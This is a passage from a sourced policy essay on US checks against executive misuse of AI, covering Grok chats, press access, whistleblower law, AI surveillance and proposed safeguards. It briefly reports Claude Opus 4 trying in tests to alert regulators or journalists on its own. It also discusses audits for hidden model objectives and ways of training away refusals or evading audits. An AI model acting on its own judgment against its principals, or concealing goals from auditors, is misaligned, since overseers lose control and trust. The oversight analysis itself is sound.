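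In the other story, TIME magazine reported on October 1, 2026, that Trump had spent hours questioning Grok, xAI's chatbot, during an Oval Office meeting with Elon Musk in December 2025. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (2026) summarizes the account, which came from an unnamed official who was present. Trump asked about his presidency and his legacy, and about how Venezuelans would react if Maduro were captured. Grok answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would likely celebrate.

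No evidence has emerged that this answer led to the raid, as The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) points out. Trump presumably also had intelligence assessments on the same question. The report shows at most that he consulted a chatbot, owned by a man with large government contracts, about an operation he ordered within weeks.

Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia wrote to Trump on October 28, demanding that he preserve his official exchanges with chatbots under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which makes a president's official records public property. They also asked for a briefing by November 11. A White House official told Politico that the White House "preserves all required records in accordance with the law", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*. That leaves open whether the White House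 considers the Grok chats required records. Raskin and Garcia would be in line to chair the Judiciary and Oversight Committees if Democrats won the House, according to Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*. Democrats won the House days later, so those committees could subpoena the chats from January.

The White House may not have the chats. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records* reports that the letter asks about conversations on commercial platforms outside official record systems. If Trump used Musk's account, xAI might have the only copy, though nobody has reported whose account it was. The National Archives tells ordinary agencies to keep AI exchanges they rely on for decisions, but lets each agency judge when that applies, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations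 questioned by House duo*.

The letter also cited press reports about two possible AI failures. In one, an intelligence report based on a chatbot's output misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo, and the military prepared to intercept the ship. The other was the strike that killed 123 children at an Iranian school. Some reports raise the possibility that overreliance on AI contributed to the strike, but that is not established. Neither case has a known connection to Grok.

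The Claude and Grok stories both came from anonymous sources and appeared after the operation was over. Reports like these can help Congress ask about the next operation, but they come too late to stop the one they describe.

### Access to the White House and the Pentagon

Since 2025 the administration has tried to control which reporters can watch it work. In February of that year, the White House shut the Associated Press (AP) out of the Oval Office and Air Force One because the AP still used the name Gulf of Mexico, which Trump had changed to Gulf of America. Judge Trevor McFadden, a Trump appointee on the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, ruled for the AP in *Associated Press v. Budowich* (2025).

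A D.C. Circuit panel suspended most of his order in June 2025. Judges Neomi Rao and Gregory Katsas, who later ruled against Anthropic, held that the president "retains discretion over who has access" to such spaces (Mint's *US Court Rules Trump Can Exclude Journalists From Oval Office*). The AP kept its access to the larger East Room. The full court left the panel's decision in place in July, with no noted dissents (The Spokesman-Review's *Appeals court lets White House exclude Associated Press*).

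In September 2026 Trump went further and revoked the White House passes of more than 70 journalists from CNN, MS NOW and Politico. He blamed "two years of unfair and negative coverage", and his lawyers cited national security only days later (NPR's *Judge orders Trump administration to restore journalists' access to White House* (2026)). Within a week, Judge Timothy Kelly, another Trump appointee, ordered the administration to restore the passes. On October 13 he issued a preliminary injunction, finding that Trump had probably retaliated against the outlets for their reporting. The government said it would appeal.

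Kelly's order covers the press area, which is open to many reporters, but not the Oval Office or Air Force One. The White House has continued to keep CNN out of some of those smaller spaces, according to NPR's *CNN, MS NOW and Politico prevail against White House* (2026). Kelly also said that Trump's concerns about accuracy might have some basis and that the government may act against unlawful disclosure of secrets.

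Other news organizations also resisted. Five television networks usually take turns filming the president and share the footage. When the White House removed CNN from the rotation, the other four refused to take part, so no major American network showed live coverage the day China's leader, Xi Jinping, visited (Associated Press' *3 US news outlets return to White House*). The Justice Department then opened an antitrust investigation of all five. The theory has some legal basis, since competitors can break antitrust law by jointly refusing to deal with someone, but the networks had acted in response to the president's ban.

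Under rules Hegseth introduced in October 2025, reporters could lose their Pentagon passes for seeking information the department had not authorized for release. Dozens of journalists gave up their passes rather than agree. In March 2026 Judge Paul Friedman held that the policy violated the First and Fifth Amendments, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) recounted in a second case that June. The Pentagon responded to the March ruling by requiring an escort for every reporter in the building. Friedman blocked that rule twice, and each time a D.C. Circuit panel suspended his order by a 2–1 vote, in April and July.

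The escort rule therefore stayed in force during the appeal. The July majority reasoned that the rule applied to all reporters equally (CBS News' *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters*). That majority included an Obama appointee and Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented in Anthropic's favor, so the judges did not divide strictly along party lines. Judge J. Michelle Childs, who dissented in April, wrote that reporters can hardly speak candidly with staff while an escort is "looming over their shoulders". The Pentagon says unauthorized disclosures have fallen since it tightened access (Associated Press' *Pentagon can require reporters to be escorted during appeal process, judges rule* (2026)). Nobody outside the department has confirmed this, and a fall in leaks could mean fewer dangerous disclosures, fewer reports of misconduct, or both.

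Pentagon press passes may matter less for reporting on secret AI programs than for daily coverage. The Wall Street Journal and other outlets gave up their passes in October 2025, and the Journal still published the Claude story four months later. The story's sources may not have worked at the Pentagon.

### Licenses, mergers and searches

Television companies also have to worry about their regulator. The Federal Communications Commission has begun an early review of the licenses of ABC's local stations, and the stations could lose them. In 2025 CBS settled a private lawsuit by Trump days before the commission's chairman approved the sale of CBS's parent company, though the timing does not prove a bargain. Some regulation is legitimate, because broadcasters use public airwaves and have a legal duty to serve the public interest. But a network with a merger pending has a financial reason to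 drop a story about the president. TIME and the Wall Street Journal need no broadcast license, so this threat is weaker against them.

The greater danger for a source is an investigation that identifies them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that reporters have no constitutional right to refuse to testify before a grand jury, and Congress has never passed a law letting them refuse. In 2025 the Justice Department dropped a Biden-era rule that had largely stopped prosecutors from seizing reporters' records in leak cases.

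In January 2026, FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter who covers the federal workforce, and took her phone and computers. They were investigating a contractor accused of keeping classified documents. A month earlier, Natanson had written that more than a thousand current and former federal employees had contacted her. In February a magistrate judge ruled that the court, not prosecutors, would search the devices. The ruling gave some protection to sources unconnected to the case, but other officials now know that agents can seize a reporter's phone.

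The press has much stronger legal protection once it has a story. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. But the government can still prosecute a source who leaks secret documents.

### Whom the law protects

An official who gives classified information to a reporter can go to prison under the Espionage Act of 1917, even if the information reveals a crime. Courts do not allow a defense that the disclosure served the public. Daniel Hale, a former intelligence analyst who gave a reporter documents about drone strikes, was sentenced to 45 months in prison in 2021.

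If the information is unclassified, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most federal employees who reveal evidence of lawbreaking or serious abuse, even to the press, unless a statute forbids the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy. In 2015 the Supreme Court applied the act to Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to cut security on overnight flights. A department regulation prohibited the disclosure, but the Court held that only a statute could remove his protection. An agency rule alone therefore can't remove protection from employees who reveal such wrongdoing involving an unclassified AI system.

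| Who discloses | What the law protects | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Most federal employees | Unclassified evidence of lawbreaking, told to anyone; classified evidence, told to an inspector general or certain other officials | Enforcement depends on officials the president can fire |
| Intelligence employees | Reports to an inspector general and, by set steps, to Congress | No protection for going to the press |
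| Employees of military contractors | Reports of lawbreaking on a contract, told to Congress, an inspector general and some others | Excludes the press and intelligence agencies' contracts |
| Safety staff at large AI developers in California | Reports of catastrophic danger or breaches of SB 53, told to managers or the authorities | Few employees and few subjects |

The whistleblower procedure for intelligence officers can work. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress. The inspector general then told lawmakers that the complaint existed, and they received it in late September. Trump has since fired many inspectors general, so a future complaint might depend on one who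 is less willing to tell Congress.

SB 53 mainly protects staff who manage the most serious safety risks, and its threshold for a catastrophe is too high to cover most political abuse. California's general whistleblower law is more useful because it protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, but it does not authorize anyone to disclose classified information.

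Private agreements can also keep people silent. In 2024 reporters revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between promising not to criticize it and risking their vested shares. The company dropped the practice after the story. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with members of both parties in May 2025, would make such agreements unenforceable against protected reports. These would include reports to regulators or Congress of any violation of federal law in the development or use of AI, which could include unlawful surveillance. Like the defense bill, it will expire on January 3 unless the outgoing Congress passes it.

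### Does AI make leaks less likely?

There is little direct evidence on this question, so most of what follows is conjecture. AI could reduce leaks by reducing the number of people who know about a program. To use invented numbers, if each person independently had a 0.5% chance per year of telling a reporter, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be 63% with 200 people and about 10% with 20. Losing potential sources may matter more than losing people who might refuse orders, because one source can expose a program that one refusal would not stop.

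AI could also make sources easier to catch. In 2017 investigators identified Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor, partly because records showed that only six people had printed the document she leaked, and that one of them, Winner, had emailed the news site that received it. Software could run such checks across every file and message. It would flag many innocent employees, but knowing they were monitored might be enough to keep people quiet.

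Other features of AI could make leaks more likely. The military's use of Claude involved at least the Pentagon, Palantir and Anthropic, so several groups of employees, with different loyalties, could know something about it. A few pages of logged prompts could also reveal what officials wanted, which might otherwise take dozens of interviews. A model might even report wrongdoing itself, though the Pentagon is unlikely to buy one that would. In artificial tests that Anthropic described in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to alert regulators or journalists to apparent fraud.

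A leaked log would also be easy to forge. Officials could dismiss a real one as fake, and a newspaper might have no way to check it against the classified system.

Large programs with several suppliers will probably continue to leak. A secret is more likely to last if only the president and a few aides know it, use a model the government runs itself, and control the logs. The Grok meeting was almost that small, and someone in the room still talked, but the public only learned of it about nine months later.

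## Would the checks stop AI surveillance of Americans?

Suppose a federal agency decides to keep track of the president's political opponents. It gathers tax, benefit and travel records from other departments, buys phone location data, and collects people's public posts. An advanced AI model matches all this to names and writes a profile of each person. Officials then use the profiles to choose whose taxes to audit and whose bags to search at the airport.

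No public evidence shows that any agency has built such a program. But the government already has most of the components, and different laws cover each one.

### Location data

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires the police to get a warrant. For decades it gave little protection to information people shared with companies. The Supreme Court held in the 1970s that customers had no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records or the phone numbers they dialed. The Court began to retreat from this "third-party doctrine" in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), ruling that police had conducted a search when they obtained a week of a suspect's phone location records.

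The Court went further on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had made Google hand over location data for phones near the scene. Google logged each phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. The justices held 6–3 that obtaining this data was a search, although it covered only two hours. Justice Elena Kagan pointed out that even this much data would let officers see who had attended "a gun show, say, or a political rally".

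The agency in the example would therefore normally need a warrant to make a company reveal where opponents had been, but it may be able to buy similar data. Many phone apps pass users' locations to advertising companies, and data brokers collect and resell this information. Kagan wrote about police who "demand the information". Government lawyers had already read *Carpenter* as applying when the government compels disclosure but not when it buys data, according to the Brennan Center (2026). The FBI confirmed to the Senate in March 2026 that it again buys data that can track Americans (Engadget's *Don't be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data*). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Defense Intelligence Agency also buy such data, and the National Security Agency has bought records of web browsing, according to the newsletter This Week in Security (2026).

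Supporters of allowing purchases argue that a hedge fund or a private detective can buy the same data, and that the seller is free to refuse. Opponents reply that *Chatrie* depended on how much the data reveals and on the fact that users never meaningfully chose to share it, and neither changes when the government pays. The opponents' reading fits Kagan's reasoning better, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on purchases. According to a summary by the Wisconsin State Public Defender (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, regarded the location data as Chatrie's own property. On that view, a broker might have no right to sell the data.

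Congress has not banned government agencies from buying customer data through brokers. A 1986 privacy law stops some companies from selling this data to the government but does not cover brokers, so a company can sell to a broker that then sells to an agency. The House passed a bill in April 2024 to ban such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

### Government records

The Privacy Act of 1974 comes closest to prohibiting the program. It forbids agencies to keep records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person concerned authorizes the records or they are relevant to an authorized law enforcement activity. An agency would break that rule by keeping a file on someone because she criticized the president, but it might not if officials called her a possible threat. In September 2025 Trump told federal terrorism task forces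 to investigate networks behind political violence, and his memorandum listed "anti-capitalism" among the common threads in that violence. An agency could cite the memorandum to claim the law enforcement exception, although the memorandum is about violence and is not evidence of political profiling.

The act's limits on sharing are looser. An agency ordinarily needs a person's consent to give her records to another agency. But it can share them without consent if it publishes a notice declaring the transfer a "routine use", or if a law enforcement agency requests them in writing.

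People who win a Privacy Act case often get little. The Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that they can recover only for provable financial loss, which excludes most of the harm from surveillance. In *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, Bloch-Wehba (2026) argues that the act needs wider coverage and independent oversight.

### Intelligence rules and Section 702

Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, governs intelligence collection that no statute covers. It lets intelligence agencies collect publicly available information about Americans under procedures approved by the attorney general. Under the Defense Department's procedures, publicly available information includes data that anyone can buy. *Legal Loopholes and Data for Dollars* (Shenkman, Franklin and colleagues, 2021) called such uses of the term overbroad and misleading. The department's procedures also forbid collecting information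 solely to monitor protected speech, but they depend on the order, which a president can change at any time. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed in 2007 that Justice Department lawyers had secretly advised that a president may depart from an executive order without announcing it.

A court oversees Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies make American companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. Agencies had 349,823 targets under it in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They may not target Americans. But if an American opponent of the president emailed a foreign target, the messages would be in a database that the FBI could search for the opponent's name without a warrant.

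The FBI has misused those searches under presidents of both parties. Between 2020 and early 2022, its staff ran more than 278,000 that broke the rules, including searches about racial justice protesters, suspected Capitol rioters and donors to a congressional campaign (*FBI Section 702 query violations*). The FBI then tightened its approval rules, and Congress wrote them into law in 2024. Reported searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, told Congress that the true number may be much higher because the FBI does not track every search.

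Courts disagree about whether the FBI needs a warrant to search communications the government already holds. In early 2025 a federal judge in New York became the first to require one, and the case is now before an appeals court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. Defenders of the current practice say the government may read what it has lawfully collected. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a search to the FBI getting a tax fraud suspect's returns from the IRS. But federal law generally requires a judge's order before investigators of non-tax crimes may see a tax return, which weakens the comparison.

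Section 702 lapsed for the first time on June 12, 2026. Democratic support for renewal had collapsed after Trump briefly put Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, in charge of the intelligence agencies (Sledge (2026), *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). A short extension failed in the House by 198 votes to 218, far below the two-thirds it needed (Recording Law (2026), *FISA Section 702 Lapses for the First Time After House Vote*).

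The lapse did not stop the surveillance. A secret court had approved a year of collection in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay in force until they expire, probably on March 17, 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target. Two Republican committee chairmen have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

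Intelligence officials want Congress to restore the law, and the government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the program (Michigan Public (2026)). The senior Democrats on both intelligence committees support renewal before January. One Republican senator told Politico that the aim was to attach renewal to the annual defense bill. Senator Ron Wyden and others want a warrant requirement first. Lawmakers had not settled the matter by November 18.

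### Which steps are lawful?

| Step | Main legal limit | Would an "all lawful uses" clause allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Collect public posts | Rule against recording protected speech | Usually, if officials give a security reason |
| Buy location data | None that the Supreme Court has settled | Probably |
| Get records from other departments | Privacy Act, and stricter rules for tax returns | Often |
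| Search Section 702 data for an American | FBI approval and a permitted purpose | For some purposes |
| Make a company reveal phone locations | Fourth Amendment | Usually only with a warrant |
| Profile people because of their politics | First Amendment and Privacy Act | No |

An agency could therefore do most of this surveillance lawfully, or at least arguably so, as long as nobody established its purpose. Anthropic made a similar complaint about outdated surveillance law when it refused the Pentagon's terms. A request for a model to summarize one person's records and posts can look the same whether the user is looking for fraud or for something embarrassing.

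### The cost of reading everything

Until recently, an agency could not have hired enough people to read so many messages. For illustration, a million people who each write 50 messages a day, at 30 tokens (about 22 words) per message, would produce 1.5 billion tokens a day. At $2 per million input tokens, a model could read them for $3,000 a day, or about $1.1 million a year. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so the same job would take more than 9,000 full-time readers, who would cost about $750 million a year at $80,000 each.

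The $2 price is an assumption. Developers' list prices in early 2026 ranged from about 10 cents per million input tokens for small models to $5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus, which would put the daily bill between $150 and $7,500. Having the model write a 10-token label for every message, at $10 per million output tokens, would add $5,000 a day. The agency would also have to pay for the data and for staff to check the results, since a model that mislabeled 1% of the messages would make 500,000 mistakes a day. But even if the total were ten times higher, a large department could easily afford it.

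An agency would still generally need a court order to read private messages. A program limited to public posts would have less to read and cost less than in the calculation, because few people post in public 50 times a day.

### What the government has combined since 2025

In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to share unclassified records with one another and to remove "information silos". The stated purpose was to find waste and fraud, which is reasonable because agencies that cannot compare records may keep paying benefits to people who have died.

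Much of the sharing since then has served immigration enforcement. In April 2025, ICE gave Palantir a contract of about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officials choose people to deport and track whether they leave. That September, the news site 404 Media reported that ICE was buying tools from the company Penlink that combine phone locations with social media posts. These purchases show that the technology in the example is for sale and that a federal agency wants it, although ICE says it targets people it believes are in the country illegally.

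Courts have allowed the administration access to some records, including the Social Security files that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team wanted. A judge in California blocked ICE from using Medicaid data in August 2025, but in December let it have basic details such as addresses. ICE also asked the IRS for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received about 47,000 that August. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ruled in November that this arrangement was probably unlawful and suspended it. In February 2026, a D.C. Circuit panel in a separate case read the tax law more favorably to the government.

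In January 2026 the Justice Department told a court that a member of Musk's team at Social Security had signed a "voter data agreement" with an advocacy group that hoped to overturn election results in some states. Social Security said it had not seen evidence that anyone gave the agency's data to the group.

The second episode targeted noncitizens, but it is the best documented recent case in which federal officials compiled files on people because of their political speech. A Homeland Security official testified in July 2025 that analysts had worked through a list of about 5,000 campus protesters, taken mostly from a pro-Israel website, and written reports on some of them. A federal judge ruled that September that the administration had violated the First Amendment by trying to deport people for their views. People wrote the reports, but AI would make it easy to write one on everyone on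 the list.

### The privacy board

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to examine programs like these when they concern terrorism. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. On January 21, 2025, the White House told Democratic members Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten to resign within two days, then fired them when they refused, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The third Democrat also lost her seat, which left Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member.

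A district judge ruled the two men's removal unlawful in May 2025, but an appeals panel suspended that ruling in July because the statute does not expressly limit the president's power to fire board members (D.C. Circuit, 2025). The appeals court waited for the decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* before hearing the case. In November 2026 the men's lawyer argued that Congress had shown it wanted an independent board when it moved the board out of the president's office and deleted a key clause from its statute (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). After *Slaughter*, the men may lose even if the judges accept that argument.

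A victory would not restore the quorum either, because only LeBlanc and Williams would be serving. LeBlanc's term runs until 2028, but Felten could have stayed only until January 2026.

The board still works in a reduced form. A 2024 policy lets its staff publish reports as long as one member remains, as Williams has explained. In April 2026 a PCLOB staff report (2026) called Section 702 one of the country's most valuable tools and praised recent reforms. Wyden said the report told Trump to "do more warrantless spying on Americans" (Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026)). But the staff have also found that the FBI's way of ranking domestic terrorism threats lacks "rigor and clarity", according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*, so they do not simply repeat the administration's views. Williams's term ended in January 2026, and if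 the one-year limit that applied to Felten applies to her, she must leave by late January 2027. Unless someone replaced her, the staff would then be unable to publish under the 2024 policy.

### Who would find out?

Each check would come across the program at a different point.

| Check | When it would probably learn | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who hold the records | When the agency asks for them | The president can replace those who refuse |
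| The AI company | While the model runs, if it can see the prompts | Each request looks ordinary |
| Inspectors general | When an employee complains | The president can dismiss them |
| Privacy board | If officials call the program counterterrorism | It can only advise |
| Surveillance court | If the agency uses Section 702 data | It does not review purchases |
| States | When the agency wants voter or police camera data | They control only their own data |
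| Congress | After a leak, or in reply to a subpoena | Months of delay |
| Courts | When someone sues | Most targets could not show standing |
| Press | From a contract notice or an insider | Few people may know |

If the agency needed confidential records from another department, a court would probably be the first check to act. Such transfers usually involve written agreements and sometimes public notices, and unions and advocacy groups now watch for them. But the court might act only after the records had been shared. In the tax case, the two agencies signed their agreement in April 2025, and Kollar-Kotelly suspended it seven months later, after ICE had the addresses. She could act even then because tax law is unusually strict. A judge would have fewer legal grounds to intervene if the agency wanted travel records, which Homeland Security already holds.

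A program that relied on purchased data and public posts would not need a transfer, and the press would probably reveal it. ICE's purchases became known partly because federal agencies publish many of their contracts. Intelligence agencies publish far fewer, so a reporter would need a source inside the agency. The AI developer might notice the program before the press did if it ran the filters around its model itself, as OpenAI says it does for the Pentagon. But the agency could use a company with looser terms, or run an open model on its own computers.

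If the surveillance were exposed, the dispute would shift to the agency's motive. Officials would say they were looking for violent extremists, and some of the people in the files might be violent. To prove otherwise, a court or committee would need to know how the agency chose people, and the best evidence might be the prompts it gave the AI. A prompt to find the president's critics would prove a political motive, but careful officials would instead ask for everyone who attended certain rallies, which would leave the motive in dispute.

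## Which proposed safeguards would work under current law?

Lawmakers, lawyers and AI researchers have proposed many ways to limit the executive's use of AI. Most need a new law, which the president could veto. After *Slaughter*, the president can also fire the officials who would run many of these safeguards. Even a safeguard that avoids both problems may fail if the administration hides what it is doing or won't enforce the rules against itself.

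### Bans on particular uses

On March 17, 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. According to Slotkin's office (2026), it would require a person to authorize any killing by the Pentagon's autonomous weapons and would forbid the department to use AI to launch nuclear weapons or spy on Americans. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand announced a bill on the same subjects in June, but it had no cosponsors at that point, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).

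A statutory ban would bind the Pentagon more firmly than its own directive on autonomous weapons, which it can rewrite. It would also immediately narrow what every "all lawful uses" contract permits. *Slaughter* does not threaten such a ban, because the ban does not depend on protecting anyone from dismissal.

How well these safeguards would work depends heavily on their wording. According to Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, Slotkin's bill forbids autonomous killing "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The Pentagon's directive already uses nearly the same phrase, and it does not require a person to approve each attack. The magazine describes the surveillance ban as applying to spying without a legal reason. An agency that profiled the president's critics could probably claim a legal reason for most of its steps, so the ban might stop little of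 the profiling.

According to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, Slotkin expected her text to go into the base version of the 2027 defense bill, which would be harder to veto than a separate ban. She took its expected inclusion as a sign of bipartisan agreement, but a ban may attract that agreement partly because it changes so little.

Someone also has to enforce a ban, and a president's own Justice Department may not. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that Congress let people sue the federal government if its AI agents harm them unlawfully. It illustrates the gap in current law with a state prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under a civil rights law that applies to any "person" who violates constitutional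 rights with state authority. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the software is not a person, the staff were deceived, and the state may be immune.

A law creating a new right to sue would have to explicitly waive the federal government's immunity. In 2012 a federal appeals court threw out damages for two lawyers whose calls the government had wiretapped without a warrant, because the surveillance law they relied on did not clearly allow damages against the government. Congress could also set a minimum payment so that victims would not have to prove financial loss. But plaintiffs would still need standing, which Congress cannot waive, and people who never learn that a model profiled them will not sue. A duty to notify them afterward would help. Federal wiretap law already requires notice to the targets of criminal wiretaps,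 usually within 90 days after the tap ends, though judges can postpone it.

### Congressional approval for each system

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), proposes a broader ban. Congress would list the government functions most open to abuse, such as criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence and domestic military operations. Using advanced AI for these functions would be illegal unless Congress had approved the particular system. Narrow tools and testing would be exempt.

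To get approval, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its test results, its safeguards, and who would use it and for what purpose. Congress could then pass an ordinary law allowing the system, perhaps with an expiry date or a rule that voids the approval if officials ignore the safeguards. Federal employees and suppliers who willfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties.

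If Congress banned the president from using AI in certain functions without its approval, the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling against legislative vetoes would not be an obstacle, because each approval would itself be a law. The ban would be hard to pass over a veto. Once it was in force, however, the president would need a new law to use AI in those functions, and either chamber could block that law by doing nothing.

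A hostile administration could still break the ban in secret, and the president could pardon those involved. Suppliers would probably be more cautious than officials, since they could not count on a pardon.

The main objection is that Congress is too slow and divided to judge complicated software, and might block systems that would catch criminals or save money. A majority loyal to the president might also approve whatever he asked for. O'Keefe accepts the concern about gridlock but thinks automating the executive without more oversight from Congress would be disastrous. He would give Congress its own AI research office, with separate majority and minority staffs, some shared nonpartisan experts, and secure computers for examining classified systems.

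### Technical controls and outside scrutiny

Davidson and colleagues recommend a set of measures to keep a few people from misusing AI. Some could begin now.

| Measure | Can it start without a new law? | What a hostile administration could do |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Yes; the Pentagon already plans it | Drop any supplier that limits use |
| Logs open to Congress or courts | Only in part, through subpoenas and court orders | Claim secrecy, or use a system that keeps no log |
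| Audits for hidden loyalties | Yes, if the developer agrees | Keep auditors away from classified versions |
| Published rules for models | Yes, for commercial models | Classify the rules for its own models |
| Top models for courts, Congress and auditors | Mostly; they can buy commercial ones | Withhold classified models and staff security clearances |

Buying military AI from several suppliers limits the damage that any one disloyal developer can do. Davidson and colleagues warn that having different manufacturers is not enough if they all use the same company's AI to design or steer their weapons. Having several suppliers also gives little protection against a president, who can choose the most compliant one.

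Logs would help overseers learn what officials asked a model to do. Davidson and colleagues want reviewers to look for patterns across many sessions, because each request may seem harmless on its own. Software can make a log tamper-resistant by adding to each entry a code computed from the previous entry, so that changing an old entry breaks the sequence. Someone outside the agency must hold a copy of the codes, or officials could recompute them all. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, ask whether government AI could also send committees real-time updates or answer subpoenas automatically. The president would probably object that this reveals privileged or classified material. Judges could avoid part of that dispute by reading the relevant entries in private.

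An audit for hidden loyalties looks for a goal that a developer has concealed in a model. Davidson and colleagues say auditors need the model's internals, its training data and, ideally, the code that trained it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model with a concealed objective. Three teams found it, while the fourth, which had no access to the internals or training data, did not. The objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model's answers, so the exercise is only indirect evidence about detecting loyalty to a person. Such an audit would also not flag a model that openly put the president's orders above the law.

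Published rules would expose that kind of model. Many developers already write a "model spec", a document describing how a model should behave. For military systems, Davidson and colleagues propose showing the full document to several overseers and publishing a redacted version, along with evidence of how well the model follows it. That would let Congress object before an agency relied on the model. Classified rules would be much harder to check, so Congress would need to require disclosure to its committees as a condition of purchase.

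The last measure would keep the executive from having far better advice than everyone else. Davidson and colleagues say trusted outsiders, including legislators from several parties, should get the same access as the head of state. If a capability is too dangerous to share, those outsiders should at least monitor its use. Courts may need the most help, since they have small staffs and often depend on the government's account of its own technology. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that better tools could also weaken the case for judges to defer to the executive's expertise.

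### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders and illegal methods of carrying out lawful ones. They contrast this "law-following AI" with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when getting caught breaking it would hurt the person it serves. They are mainly concerned with future agents that can do anything an expert can do on a computer. Unlike human officials, such agents would not fear prison.

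Suppose an official tells an AI agent to collect a senator's tax returns. The agent would have to find the relevant law and establish the facts, such as whether a judge has approved the request. Because some laws depend on intent, it might also have to judge why the official wants the returns. It would then estimate how likely the request is to be illegal and decide whether to comply, refuse or consult a lawyer. O'Keefe and colleagues think agents should follow some laws more strictly than others. Obeying the Constitution matters much more than obeying a rule against jaywalking, and an agent that refused whenever it had a doubt would be useless.

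They see problems with each way an agent could decide unclear cases. If it relied on its own reading of the law, it might reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it throughout the government. It could instead predict how a court would rule, as federal judges do when they guess how a state's highest court would interpret state law. The prediction would have to ignore the chances of bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a pardon. But many rules that bind the executive never come before a court, so the agent would have little basis for predicting how a court would apply them.

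Courts would settle disputes about what the law requires. That could give one judge enormous power, because a single ruling might change how every government agent behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to three district judges chosen at random from around the country.

A harder problem is that the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI agents to reject some of those interpretations. *Slaughter* strengthens the government's argument that Congress cannot. Congress could reply that it is setting standards for equipment, and that the president can still give the task to a human official. This reply would be most convincing if agents had to refuse only what a statute or court had clearly forbidden.

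### Retraining

An agency that controls a model can often train away its refusals. Davidson and colleagues warn that any fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) could produce a model that breaks its original rules. O'Keefe and colleagues would require government AI agents to pass a legal compliance test before deployment, but the result applies only to the version tested.

A digital fingerprint of the model would show whether anyone had changed it, if an outsider could check the copy in use. O'Keefe's approval scheme would let Congress permit security fixes while forbidding changes that adapt a system to riskier purposes. The 2025 article also suggests building chips that run only certified agents. None of these safeguards works if the agency controls the fingerprints, the tests and the chips. The agency could also show inspectors an approved model and run another in secret.

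Law-following AI would work better against a lawless subordinate than against a president, because a junior official usually can't retrain the agency's model. The president can order people to retrain it, though they could refuse or report the order.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could also treat an unapproved agent's directives as unlawful and set them aside, much as they do with unlawful regulations. This would discourage an agency from using such an agent to deny benefits or impose fines, because courts might overturn those decisions. It would do little about surveillance that had already happened.

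### Do developers become the judges?

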